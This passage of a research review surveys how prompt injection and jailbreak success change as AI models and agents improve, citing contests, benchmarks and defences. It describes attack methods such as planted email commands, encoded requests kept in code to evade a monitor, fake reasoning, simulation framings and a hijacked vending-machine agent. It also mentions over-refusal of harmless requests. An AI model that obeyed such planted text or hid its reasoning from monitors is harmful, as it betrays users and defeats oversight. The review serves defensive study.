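(The table omits Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose published outcomes do not add up to 50.)

Attacks on Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4.6 succeeded equally often, but failed for different reasons. Inability stopped 22 of the 50 attacks on Sonnet 3.7, which failed to reach the page in 15 runs and bungled the attacker's task in 7. Opus 4.6 always reached the page and finished any attacker's task it started, so its only protection was recognising the attack, which it did 25 times. Its greater resistance only made up for the protection that Sonnet 3.7 got from inability. If Opus 4.6 had resisted as often but reached the page and finished the task at Sonnet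 3.7's rates, only about 27% of attacks would have succeeded.

Liao and colleagues chose these 50 tasks because they had worked best against earlier agents, so the success rates are much higher than an ordinary attack would achieve. The choice also favoured tasks the earlier agents could finish, so the table probably understates how much inability protected those agents.

In newer tests, a failed attack is more likely to mean that the agent resisted. In *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees*, Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues (2026) found that the original WASP attacks no longer worked on recent models. They wrote stronger ones, which succeeded 17% of the time against Claude Sonnet 4. That agent completed all of the harmless tasks, so it could clearly find its way around the site. However, those tasks only involved reading a page and posting a comment, so they do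 not prove that it could have done everything the attackers wanted.

*BrowseSafe++* (2026) offers similar indirect evidence. Its attackers could revise each attack up to 64 times. When they tried to change something in an application rather than influence the agent's answer, they succeeded on 59% of tasks with Claude Haiku 4.5, 29% with GPT-5.5 and 8% with Claude Sonnet 5. If even Haiku can make these changes, inability is unlikely to explain the stronger models' lower rates.

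The same model can complete more attacks when it is set to reason more. In *When Coding Agents Get Arms* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra controlled robot arms, and the attacks included openly harmful orders as well as instructions planted in emails. No model refused or asked for confirmation in any recorded run, so the differences in success should mostly reflect how well the robot did the task. Attacks succeeded 72% of the time when Astra used little reasoning, 75% at the medium setting and 94% at the highest. The percentages are consistent with only about 36 cases per setting, so the exact size of the rise is uncertain. Still, anyone who can raise the reasoning setting can quickly remove some of the protection that comes from the system's weakness at the task.

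### Jailbroken answers that are wrong

A jailbroken model may complete its task and do it badly. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured this loss. It is hard to tell whether a model's instructions for a weapon would work, so they made models refuse questions with known answers, such as school mathematics, and then jailbroke them. The jailbreak tax is the share of normal accuracy that the model loses:

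jailbreak tax = (normal accuracy − accuracy when jailbroken) / normal accuracy.

The second accuracy counts only the questions that the jailbroken model answers. If a model normally gets 90% right and gets 60% right after a jailbreak, the tax is one third.

The tax ranged from almost nothing to 92%, and the jailbreaks that worked most often did not consistently have the lowest or highest tax. The tax was highest for jailbreaks that used a second model to rewrite the request. It was about as high for the largest Llama 3.1 model (405 billion parameters) as for the smallest (8 billion). On this evidence, better models would not have made jailbreaks more useful.

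Zhu, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic found the reverse for Claude in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026). They tried 28 jailbreaks, most of them from experienced testers who had been attacking real safeguards. They used five sets of harmless multiple-choice questions, mainly on biology, as a stand-in for dangerous ones. For each jailbreak they tried ten ways of asking and kept the best score, as a determined attacker would. On average, the jailbreaks lowered scores by 33.1% for Haiku 4.5 and 7.7% for Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning effort.

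| Questions | Haiku 4.5, normal | Haiku 4.5, jailbroken | Opus 4.6, normal | Opus 4.6, jailbroken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 65% | 39% | 92% | 87% |
| Hazardous biology (WMDP Bio) | 82% | 55% | 90% | 88% |
| Virology (VCT Text) | 48% | 33% | 72% | 67% |
| Laboratory procedures (ProtocolQA) | 54% | 38% | 67% | 67% |
| Gene cloning (CloningScenarios) | 58% | 40% | 97% | 73% |

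Most of Opus 4.6's loss came from the gene cloning questions, where its jailbreak tax was about 25%. It averaged only 3.5% on the other four sets. Even on gene cloning, the jailbroken Opus did much better than Haiku did without a jailbreak. The quality of the answer matters more to an attacker than the share lost, and a very good answer may still be good enough after a modest loss.

Multiple-choice questions also hide some of the damage to the weaker model, because guessing alone gets about 25% of the graduate-level science questions right. Haiku normally scored about 40 points above that, and the jailbreaks removed about 26 of those points, or 64% of its above-chance score. Opus lost about 8% of its above-chance score. The published averages therefore probably understate the stronger model's advantage.

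The improvement came partly from reasoning effort. Without the highest setting, Opus 4.6 had an average tax of about 11%, nearly the same as its predecessor, Opus 4.5. The improvement also came from reading codes, which 19 of the 28 jailbreaks used. Zhu and colleagues checked three models' written answers and found that Opus 4.5 could decode several codes that Haiku 4.5 could not, much as Huang's team had predicted. When Haiku answered poorly, it had often failed to decode the question.

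This may help explain why the Llama study found no such trend. A code preserves the whole question, so a better model can recover it. If a second model rewrites the question and drops a detail, even a perfect model cannot recover it. The Llama study also used different models and tasks, so this is only one possible explanation. The Anthropic study covers only one company's models, and most of its jailbreaks would not get past the company's current safeguards. But under the strongest attack it tested, which usually did get past them, Opus 4.6 lost only about 2% of its accuracy at the highest effort.

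The exception was a preliminary test on longer work, in which an agent searched the web, delegated jobs to other agents and wrote up the results. Nine jailbreaks lowered the score of a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training by 40% on average, though one lowered it by less than 2% and another by 76%. The comparable drops on the multiple-choice questions were 8% to 15%.

Much of this loss may come from the need to hide the attack. When the researchers encoded only the request, the agent decoded it once and did the rest of the work in plain text, where a monitor could have caught it. They therefore told the agent to keep writing in code and to make its helpers do the same. It managed this in about a quarter to three-quarters of its turns, depending on the code. An attacker who wasn't being watched would not need the code and might lose much less, while one who had to stay hidden throughout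 might lose more, unless they found a better way to adapt the attack.

### How fast each protection wears off

The inability to read an attack was the first limitation to disappear. GPT-4 came out within months of the first ChatGPT and could read codes that GPT-3.5 could not. By 2024 an adversary no longer had to wait for a better model, because they could invent a code that suited the model they were attacking. Weak models still cannot read very hard codes, but an adversary has no reason to use a code that the target cannot follow.

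Agents' inability to finish attacks lasted somewhat longer. Attacks that failed through incompetence fell from 22 in 50 with Sonnet 3.7 to none with Opus 4.6, which came out about a year later. Those attacks took only a few steps on a computer. Agents will probably keep failing for longer at extended, less familiar tasks, such as running a fraud over several weeks, because small errors accumulate. But developers are competing to build agents that can finish long tasks, and attackers can usually exploit the same abilities that make agents useful to their owners, such as installing software.

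The jailbreak tax depends more on the model than on the date. Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 came out a few months apart, and people used both at the same time. Someone who wants dangerous instructions can choose which model to jailbreak, so the heavy tax on Haiku doesn't protect the public if that person can jailbreak Opus instead. An attacker who plants an email usually can't choose which agent opens it. An agent's weakness can therefore still protect its owner after weakness has stopped protecting the public from jailbreaks, but only until the owner upgrades.

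## Does attack success rise or fall as models improve?

Most studies report only the share of attacks that succeed. That share depends on both steerability and completion, so it could rise or fall as models improve. Early evidence suggested that it rose. The Inverse Scaling Prize, a 2022 contest, collected tasks on which larger language models did worse than smaller ones. One winning task was a simple prompt injection, in which a model had to repeat sentences without following any instructions in them. Medium-sized models resisted best, and larger ones were more likely to follow the instructions. In 2024, Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues found something similar with AgentDojo, a set of tests in which agents handle simulated email, bank and travel accounts. The models that did best at the ordinary tasks tended to be easier to attack. The researchers suggested that weaker models often failed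 to complete the attacker's task even when they accepted it. Results from larger comparisons since then have been more complicated.

### A public contest against 13 models

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a contest with $40,000 in prizes, in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models. Each scenario gave an agent an ordinary job, such as checking email or fixing a program, and let the contestant write part of something the agent would read. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took a particular harmful action and hid it from the user in its final message. Contestants could see the conversation so far and knew which action they had to cause, so they had an easier task than most real attackers.

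About 3.2% of attempts succeeded. The rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Contestants succeeded against Opus in 13 of 37 scenarios and against Gemini in all 37.

The researchers compared these rates with the models' scores on GPQA Diamond, the graduate-level science exam, and found a correlation of −0.31. Attacks succeeded slightly less often on models with higher scores, but the scores accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in success rates. With so few models, chance would produce a correlation at least this strong about 30% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on the exam, yet attacks on Gemini succeeded 8.5% of the time and attacks on Kimi 4.8%.

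The trend was clearer within the Claude family, where attacks succeeded less often against more capable models. The success rate was 1.3% against Haiku 4.5, 1.0% against Sonnet 4.5 and 0.5% against Opus 4.5. Longer reasoning does not explain this, because the organisers had turned reasoning off for Sonnet and Opus but not for Haiku. However, Opus was the newest of the three, and Anthropic may have trained it better against injections. With only three models from one company, we cannot separate the effect of ability from that of safety training.

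Contestants could switch freely between models, so some models may have faced more skilful attackers than others. The researchers therefore reran 2,679 successful attacks on all 13 models and two more. Of these attacks, 2.5% worked on Opus 4.5, 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 16% on the newer Gemini 3 Pro.

That comparison favours Gemini 3 Pro, because contestants had designed some of the attacks against Gemini 2.5 Pro and none against the newer model. But the collection included at most nine attacks per model and scenario, so at most 369 were designed against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even excluding all of those, and assuming they all worked again, about 36% of the remaining attacks would have succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini 3 Pro was therefore much harder to hijack with existing attacks. New attacks designed for it would probably succeed more often, as they did against each repaired version of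 KataGo.

In the rerun, attacks that had worked on Opus also worked on every other model between 44% and 81% of the time, but none of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, worked on Opus. Opus, the stronger model, seems to lack many of the others' weaknesses but share some that nearly all of them have, and an attacker who finds one of those shared weaknesses can use it against many models.

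### Agents that do the attacker's job as well as the user's

*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on longer jobs. It gave 19 models 40 command-line tasks, such as repairing software or setting up a server, and planted commands in files, program output and other material the agents would encounter. The 56 kinds of attack included stealing passwords and installing back doors. The tests without added defences comprised 26,220 runs.

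They measured success in two ways. An AI judge read the record of each run and decided whether the planted command had influenced the agent's actions. Separately, a program looked for concrete results, such as a stolen file or a changed password. On average, the judge found that 19.6% of attacks had succeeded and the program found 15.4%. Here are some of the results:

| Model | Ordinary tasks passed, no attack | Attack succeeded, judge | Attack succeeded, program |
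|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 10% | 30% | 16% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 15% | 17% | 8% |
| GPT-5-Nano | 21% | 8% | 6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 38% | 34% | 27% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 53% | 8% | 9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 58% | 42% | 36% |
| GPT-5 | 63% | 26% | 26% |
| GPT-5.4 | 63% | 13% | 20% |

The judge's success rates correlated at −0.28 with scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. This is close to the contest's result and equally weak. The chart of this relationship also leaves out GPT-5 and GPT-5.4, two of the most capable models in the study.

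Exam scores are a poor guide to whether an agent can finish a job on a computer, so this comparison uses the share of ordinary tasks each model passed. Across the 18 models with published figures for both ordinary tasks and attacks, the correlation between task success and attack success is close to zero when the judge decides whether an attack succeeded, but about 0.5 when the program does. The second correlation remains above 0.4 without Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the most extreme case. Better agents were about as easy to influence as worse ones, but the attacks on them more often had concrete results. This would be expected if ability at ordinary work also helps an agent complete an attack. The evidence is rough because the models did not all face the same attacks.

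GPT-5, for example, often treated planted commands as a necessary part of the user's task and carried them out. It still finished the user's task in 94% of attacked runs, so the user would have had little reason to suspect anything.

Models that took more steps in normal runs were also easier to attack, with a correlation of about 0.50. Length alone does not seem to be the cause, even though a longer run might give an agent more chances to read a planted command. When Nguyen and colleagues compared runs by the same model, longer runs were no more likely to go wrong.

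The lowest success rate in the study, the judge's 3.2% for attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.6, is misleading. A spending limit cut many of the model's runs short, and the program found concrete results in 11.4% of the attacks. Even without this problem, a ranking of models may hold only for the software that runs the agent. When the researchers repeated 456 successful attacks in two commercial coding tools, Claude Code and Codex CLI, only 22% worked again.

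### Larger models and the cost of a jailbreak

Jailbreaks are another test of whether better models are safer. *Replicating TEMPEST at Scale* (Young, 2025) used TEMPEST, an automated method that holds several conversations with a model at once and continues the most promising ones. The attacker, DeepSeek V3.1, tried to get each of ten models, ranging from 12 billion to a trillion parameters, to answer 100 harmful requests.

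The attack's success rate ranged from 42% to 100% across ten models, with no significant link to model size (correlation −0.12). It succeeded on every request against Gemma 3 12B, the smallest model, and against Mistral Large 3, which is more than 50 times as large. But it succeeded at least 96% of the time against six of the ten models, so it was too strong to reveal differences among those six. DeepSeek V3.1 was both a target and the main judge, and its verdicts matched those of a separate safety model only 79% of the time on a sample.

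The number of queries the attack needed varied more. Attempting all 100 requests took 893 queries with Mistral Large 3 and 24,456 with GPT-OSS 20B, a much smaller model, including queries to the attacker and the judge. An attacker with a limited budget might give up on GPT-OSS 20B, even though 78% of the attacks on it eventually succeeded.

Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, therefore measured how much computation an attacker needs to reach a 50% success rate. They compared three sizes of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. One attack, GCG, uses the model's gradients to build a string of characters that makes the model comply, much as the attacks on image classifiers adjust pixels. The computation GCG needed rose 20-fold from the smallest model to the largest. Another attack, which used ready-made tricks from Wei and colleagues, needed less computation,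 and the amount rose only 2.8-fold. Within ten tries, it still succeeded on 94% of requests to the largest model, compared with 99% for the smallest.

Most of the 20-fold rise in compute comes from running a bigger model, and only a little from needing more steps. The largest model has about 15 times as many parameters as the smallest, so each step of the GCG attack takes about 15 times as much compute. The larger model was somewhat more resistant, since GCG's success within ten steps fell from 99% to 73%. An attacker who can choose the method would use the tricks that need little compute.

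The same study shows that further training can make a model easier to jailbreak. The researchers tested Tulu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters, after each stage of its training. The ready-made tricks succeeded on 50% of requests after the model had learned from example answers, 67% after it had also learned which answers people preferred, and 90% after a final stage that rewarded correct answers to checkable problems. The model's size and original training text did not change. The final stage was meant to improve the model's skills, but it apparently also made the model less likely to refuse, as extra training in mathematics and programming did in Yong and Bach's study of self-jailbreaking.

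### A theory in which bigger is safer

There is also a mathematical argument that larger models should be more robust. Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Bigger Is Safer*, studied a very simple transformer that sees N examples of a task in its prompt and must work out the answer to a new one. An adversary can shift the tasks it meets by a distance ρ. They prove that the worst extra error this causes is at most about

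C₁ · ρ · √(d/m) + C₂ · ρ² / √N,

where d is the number of values that describe a task, m is the width of the model's attention heads (the parts that relate one piece of the input to another), and C₁ and C₂ do not depend on ρ, m or N. A larger m shrinks the first term. As long as that term dominates, a model with heads four times as wide can tolerate about twice as large a shift. The second term does not depend on m, so widening the heads helps less and less once the first term is small.

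The theorem is about a single-layer model with simplified attention, whose tasks are linear equations. The model is given no instructions and no deliberately false information. The theorem therefore applies to an adversary who makes the task unusual, which is only one way to exploit a gap.

The researchers also tested 21 real language models with up to 7 billion parameters. They gave each model labelled examples and measured what share of the labels they could swap before its accuracy fell below 70%. In one family, a model with 0.5 billion parameters tolerated 44% swapped labels, one with 3 billion tolerated 59%, and one with 7 billion tolerated slightly less than that. The paper describes swapping at most half the labels, so it is unclear how the figures above 50% arose. If a model stays accurate when most of its examples are wrong, it must be relying on what it learned in training rather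 than the examples. That could help it resist some false claims, but the experiment did not include real jailbreaks or injections.

Nikolaus Howe and colleagues tested the effect of model size more directly. They found that without training against attacks, larger models were modestly more robust on most tasks, but not reliably so. Training a model against attacks made it more robust, but attackers gained more from extra computation than defenders did.

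### More time to reason

A developer can also improve a model's answers by letting it reason for longer, so researchers can compare the same model at different reasoning lengths. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison for two OpenAI models, o1-preview and o1-mini. In one test, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore any text between two markers. The attacker wrote that text and tried to make the model answer 42, or the correct answer plus one. In another test, the model looked up a fact on a web page that contained planted commands to reply "COMPROMISED".

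In many of these tests, attack success fell towards zero as the models reasoned for longer, even though the researchers had not trained them against the attacks. But in some cases a little more reasoning first made the attacks more successful. For an attack to work, the model needs some ability to follow what the attacker wants, as it does when a request is written in code.

Longer reasoning helped much less against harmful requests than in the arithmetic test, where it was clear which answers were wrong. Attackers could often word a harmful request so that it did not clearly break any rule, and more reasoning did not resolve the ambiguity. Zaremba and colleagues list four things a model needs to respond safely. It must be able to separate the parts of its input, such as data and instructions. There must be rules about what is allowed, the model must know them, and it must be able to apply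 them to unfamiliar cases. Their experiments concern only the last requirement. In the arithmetic test, the model was even told which text to ignore, so it did not have to work out where the text came from.

*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern in 12 smaller open models. The researchers controlled reasoning length by cutting it off at a limit or adding the word "Wait" to make the model continue. When the limit rose from 100 to 16,000 tokens, the share of planted instructions that one model, QwQ-32B, ignored rose from about 35% to 75%. The researchers attribute this mainly to their prompt, which told the model not to follow other instructions, a rule it noticed and applied better with more time. Against harmful requests, longer reasoning again made little difference.

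However, their results reversed when they examined the reasoning itself. A model may write down a secret or begin to follow a planted command while thinking, then leave this out of its answer. If each token of reasoning had an independent 0.01% chance of revealing something harmful, the chance of at least one such slip would be about 1% over 100 tokens and 80% over 16,000. In the injection test, the share of runs in which R1-Qwen-14B's reasoning stayed clean fell from about 90% to below 20% as the limit rose.

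This matters if the attacker can read the reasoning and wants something in it, such as a password. It matters less if the attacker wants the agent to act, because a command that appears in the reasoning but is then rejected does no harm. But some models use tools while they are still reasoning, and Wu and colleagues point out that bad reasoning can then lead to a bad action before the reasoning ends.

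Reasoning also seems to help most when a model is already fairly robust. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that longer reasoning gave an image-interpreting model little protection until researchers trained the part that processes images to resist attacks. Longer reasoning then helped significantly. This makes sense if the model reasons from its interpretation of the image, because an attack that corrupts the interpretation makes the model reason from false information.

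The benefit of reasoning varies widely. In Young's jailbreak study, attacks succeeded 97% of the time against Kimi K2 and 42% against Kimi K2 Thinking, which reasons before it answers. Young treats the two as the same model apart from the reasoning, but Moonshot released them separately and gave the second one further training, which may explain some of the difference. When Dziemian and colleagues reran the contest's injections, the rates were 35% without reasoning and 30% with it. The tests with robot arms suggest that more reasoning can also help a hijacked system finish the attack.

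### Attackers improve too

These studies mostly treat the attacker as fixed while the target improves, but attackers can use new models too. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) had language models try to jailbreak one another in more than 600 pairings of attacker and target. They first briefly trained 22 open models on harmful examples so that the models wouldn't refuse to act as attackers. The attackers then used four methods that imitate human persuasion, such as role play and gradual escalation, with up to 25 attempts per request.

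Better models were better attackers, and in most cases also harder targets. What mattered most was the gap between the two. To measure it, the team used MMLU-Pro scores and the logit function, logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)). This function stretches differences near 0% and 100%, so an improvement from 90% to 95% counts for about as much as one from 50% to 68%. Their typical result was

logit(success rate) = 1.73 × [logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score)] − 0.79.

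The best attacker in the study scored about 62% on the exam. The formula predicts that an attacker with a score of 62% will succeed on 68% of requests to a target that scores 40%, 31% if the target also scores 62%, and only 5% if the target scores 85%. But if the attacker switches to a model that also scores 85%, the prediction goes back up to 31%. Improving the target therefore protects it only until attackers have an equally good model. If a company keeps an old model in service, that model becomes easier to attack each time somebody releases a stronger open model.

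The researchers also predict that human attackers will become less effective. They assume that a person would score 89.8% on the exam, which by their formula gives a success rate of about 11% against a model that scores 95%. They are therefore using scores on a broad academic exam to measure skill at deception. The exam sections that best predicted a model's success as an attacker were in the social sciences, which suggests that persuasion matters more than technical knowledge. A specialist can also do far more damage than its general ability would suggest. The program that beat KataGo, for example, played Go like a beginner, and Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge that their formula might not account for a weak model trained specifically to attack.

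Four early Llama models were much harder to jailbreak than the formula predicted from their exam scores, probably because Meta had trained them to refuse so readily that they sometimes rejected harmless requests. Later Llama models fitted the general trend. Safety training can therefore outweigh a large difference in ability, and a developer can lose that protection in the next version.

Newer models usually have both higher exam scores and better safety training, so the fall in attack success against better targets may partly reflect the training. Earlier evidence on whether better models are harder to attack is also difficult to interpret. Panfilov and colleagues cite Ren and others (2024) as evidence that more capable models resist human-like jailbreaks better, while Zaremba and colleagues cite a table from the same work as evidence that robustness on jailbreak tests falls as developers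 use more computation for pretraining.

### The newest models

Developers' own reports from 2026 mostly describe better resistance to prompt injection with each release. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 was more robust than Sonnet 4.6. In its Mythos 5 report, Anthropic said the model had achieved the best result so far on an injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, and it later described Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model to date on an external benchmark. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes that model as significantly more robust to injections than GPT-5.6 Sol.

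The improvement varies across settings. On tests of coding and computer use, Mythos 5 scored between two earlier models, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed against about 0.05% of direct attacks by GPT-Red, OpenAI's attacking model, but failed more often when the attacks arrived through tools and outside content. GPT-5.6 Sol had faced GPT-Red in training, so a new attacker might succeed more often.

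Attack success can differ more between settings than between models. VentureBeat compared results from the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded. When the model controlled a graphical interface with extended reasoning turned on, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. Within 200 attempts, the attacker succeeded in 78.6% of cases, or 57.1% with additional safeguards. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, at least one of 200 would almost certainly have succeeded in every case. Some cases must therefore have been much harder to exploit than others, even with repeated attempts.

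The choice of developer still matters among recent models. Wizwand's *Indirect Prompt Injection on LivePI Total* (2026), a leaderboard from May, lists these success rates on one injection benchmark:

| Model | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 16.6% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 27.2% |
| GLM-5 | 27.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 29.6% |

These rates are far higher than those in the public contest, although several of the models are newer. The two tests used different attacks and definitions of success, so comparing their figures cannot show whether models got worse. For the same reason, results from the system cards do not form a single trend over time. The most useful comparisons test an old and a new model from the same developer against the same attacks, then let attackers adapt to each.

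### Exam scores are not measures of a world model

These studies measured exam scores, model size, reasoning time or success at ordinary tasks, which are only loosely related to the gaps that attackers exploit. None measured how accurate the models' world models were.

The attacks that worked in the public contest suggest that two gaps matter, uncertainty about who is speaking and uncertainty about what situation the model is in. The most successful strategy overall was to plant fake reasoning, which exploits the first gap and succeeded in 4.3% of attempts. The organisers had turned off most models' own reasoning, which may have affected this result. The most widely reusable attack exploits the second gap by telling the model that it is in a simulation, like the holodeck in *Star Trek*, and giving it an imaginary control panel. Contestants used 63 nearly identical versions of this story to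 break 9 models in 21 of the 41 scenarios.

A more direct study would measure those two kinds of understanding in each model and check whether they predict attack success better than exam scores do. Researchers could start with open models, using Ye and colleagues' role probes. But a correlation could arise because the same developers are good at both capability and safety training. To test whether a better world model itself affects attack success, researchers would need to take one model, improve only its grasp of who is speaking or what is happening, and attack both versions with equal effort.

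## Closing a gap or limiting what it can cost

OpenAI came close to running that experiment in *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026), which trained GPT-5-Mini to rank instructions by who gave them and had people attack it before and after the training. The original model followed the higher-ranking instruction in 63.8% of these attacks, and the retrained model did so in 88.2%. The training itself consisted of attacks, so the gain may not come entirely from a better grasp of who is speaking.

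Training of this kind tries to close a gap. Another approach is to assume the model will sometimes be wrong and restrict what an adversary can gain when it is. In the formula for expected harm, training lowers steerability, while restrictions lower completion or the harm a completed attack does. Restrictions can work even when the adversary has fooled the model completely.

### Training a model to rank its instructions

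Guo and colleagues start from OpenAI's ranking of system, developer, user and tool. Let B₀ be the set of all possible responses and Cᵢ the set of responses that satisfy the instructions of the i-th role. Working down the ranking,

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if any response is left, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ otherwise.

Suppose the developer requires an answer in the rigid data format JSON, the user asks for a list of cities, and a web page contains a demand for plain prose. Only a list of cities in JSON satisfies both the developer and the user. Such a list can't be plain prose, so the model should ignore the page's demand.

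If text on a page asks the agent to forward an email as well, the request contradicts nobody, so the rule, taken literally, would let the agent do it. OpenAI's Model Spec is stricter and gives such text no authority.

The training loop works as follows:

1. The researchers prepare a simple task with a high-ranking instruction, such as never to reveal a PIN, a blank space for a lower-ranking message, and a short program that checks the answer.
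2. A second language model writes a message for the blank space, tries it on the model in training, sees whether the attack worked, and revises it a limited number of times.
3. The model in training answers the final version several times. The program scores the answers, and reinforcement learning makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

The tasks are deliberately easy so that a wrong answer reflects a failure to rank instructions rather than a lack of skill. A model could still score well by refusing whenever the word "password" appeared, so the researchers added harmless requests that look forbidden and counted refusing them as a failure.

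This training addresses the model's uncertainty about who is speaking. It also helps the model judge which rules apply, because a safety policy in the system prompt outranks a user who argues against it. With such a policy in place, unsafe behaviour fell from 6.6% to 0.7%. Scores in science and mathematics held up, but the retrained model's answers to ordinary questions beat those of an older model, o1, 66% of the time, down from 71% before retraining. A measure of whether users like its style also fell.

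### An attacker that learns

The attacking model in that loop never changes, whereas OpenAI trained GPT-Red together with a group of defending models so that both sides improved. It rewarded GPT-Red for causing a genuine failure, and the defenders for resisting and still finishing the user's task. Each practice scenario specified what GPT-Red controlled, such as a banner on a web page or the body of an email. OpenAI then used the finished attacker to generate injections for training GPT-5.6. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an earlier attacker that the company built for its browser agent using reinforcement learning.

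On a copy of the public injection contest, GPT-Red found a successful attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human contestants. It also attacked an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office, after practising on a simulation. It got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50 too, and cancel another customer's order.

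OpenAI reports that this training left GPT-5.6's normal abilities unaffected, so the drawback is mainly the computation required, about as much as some of the company's largest post-training runs. Tseng and colleagues found that KataGo became somewhat weaker at ordinary Go after their nine rounds of similar training. The method can in principle address any of the four kinds of gap, because the attacker may use whatever works, but in practice it covers only the scenarios the developer thought to include.

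### Learning who is speaking or what attacks look like

A model trained to resist attacks can earn its reward either by tracking where each piece of text came from or by recognising familiar attacks. If it learns only to recognise attacks, it may also reject harmless messages that resemble them.

Models often rely on shortcuts. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) reports that models trained to resist attacks refused harmless requests containing certain trigger words. Removing only those words sharply reduced refusals. *The Illusion of Role Separation* (2025) describes two other shortcuts: models identified the privileged role by the type of task or by how close the text was to the start of the input. The researchers reduced the problem by changing the numbers that encode each token's position, which made text from different roles easier for the model to distinguish.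 This method gives the model better information about who is speaking and does not depend on a list of attacks.

*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test that separates the two kinds of learning better than most, because the planted text asks for something harmless but irrelevant. In one scenario, the user wants a tutoring session booked, and the planted text asks the agent to record vital signs in a health tracker. A model that only recognises dangerous requests has no basis for refusing this one, but a model that tracks who is speaking should still ignore it.

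The attacker was a team of AI agents that tried out texts, shared notes and could see the best attempts so far. The test covered four versions of Gemini and several open models, and the attacker hijacked even the most robust of them. Fewer than 1% of attacks reused from the public contest had worked on recent Gemini models, so some of their resistance there may have come from recognising harm or familiar wording. But the new test also used a stronger attacker, and the results cannot fully separate the two explanations. The test included no OpenAI models, so it does not show which kind of learning GPT-Red produced. Role probes might show this if OpenAI ran them.

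### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

Researchers usually test a defence on a fixed collection of attacks, most of them older than the defence. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) instead attacked 12 published defences with methods that repeatedly revised the attack based on the defence's responses. For most of these defences, the originally reported attack success rate was near zero.

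| Defence | How it works | Adaptive attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Sets trusted text apart with special markers | Over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Over 95% |
| RPO | Adds a safety prompt found by automated search | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on examples of jailbreaks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on examples of injections | 100% |
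| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of injections | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Screen text with a separate detector | Over 90% |
| PIGuard | Screens text with a separate detector | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text disrupts a secret test task | All |
| MELON | Reruns the agent without the user's request and compares its actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the method |

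Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching had let through as few as 1% of fixed attacks, and MetaSecAlign 2%. People were even better attackers than the automated methods. On a selection of the tests, more than 500 contestants together broke every defence, while one automated method succeeded 69% of the time.

The study gave attackers plenty of computing power and, in some tests, the detector's own confidence score. It therefore shows that these defences can be broken, but not how much an ordinary criminal would have to spend to break them. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful for stopping unsophisticated attacks. They also conclude that training on a fixed set of examples protects mainly against those examples. The method that has given image classifiers real robustness searches for new attacks at every training step, as GPT-Red's training and *IH-Challenge* do.

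Later work is consistent with this. Fixed attacks now rarely succeed against the leading models, but adaptive attacks still succeed. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) attributes such failures partly to training examples that cover too few strategies, and partly to defences that judge each piece of text in isolation without checking whether the agent's action serves the user's task. Repeated attempts also make success more likely. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5 as a programming agent, where an adaptive attacker succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt and 63% with a hundred.

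*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine set-ups against an attacker that kept evolving. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually leaked secrets. A check in ordinary program code, which inspected each response before the user saw it, prevented any leaks in 15,000 attacks.

### CaMeL on one request

In 2025, Edoardo Debenedetti and others at Google DeepMind built an agent, CaMeL, around this principle. They assumed that any model that reads a stranger's text may follow instructions in it. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains the system with the example of a user who wants the agent to find Bob's address in the latest email and remind him about a meeting.

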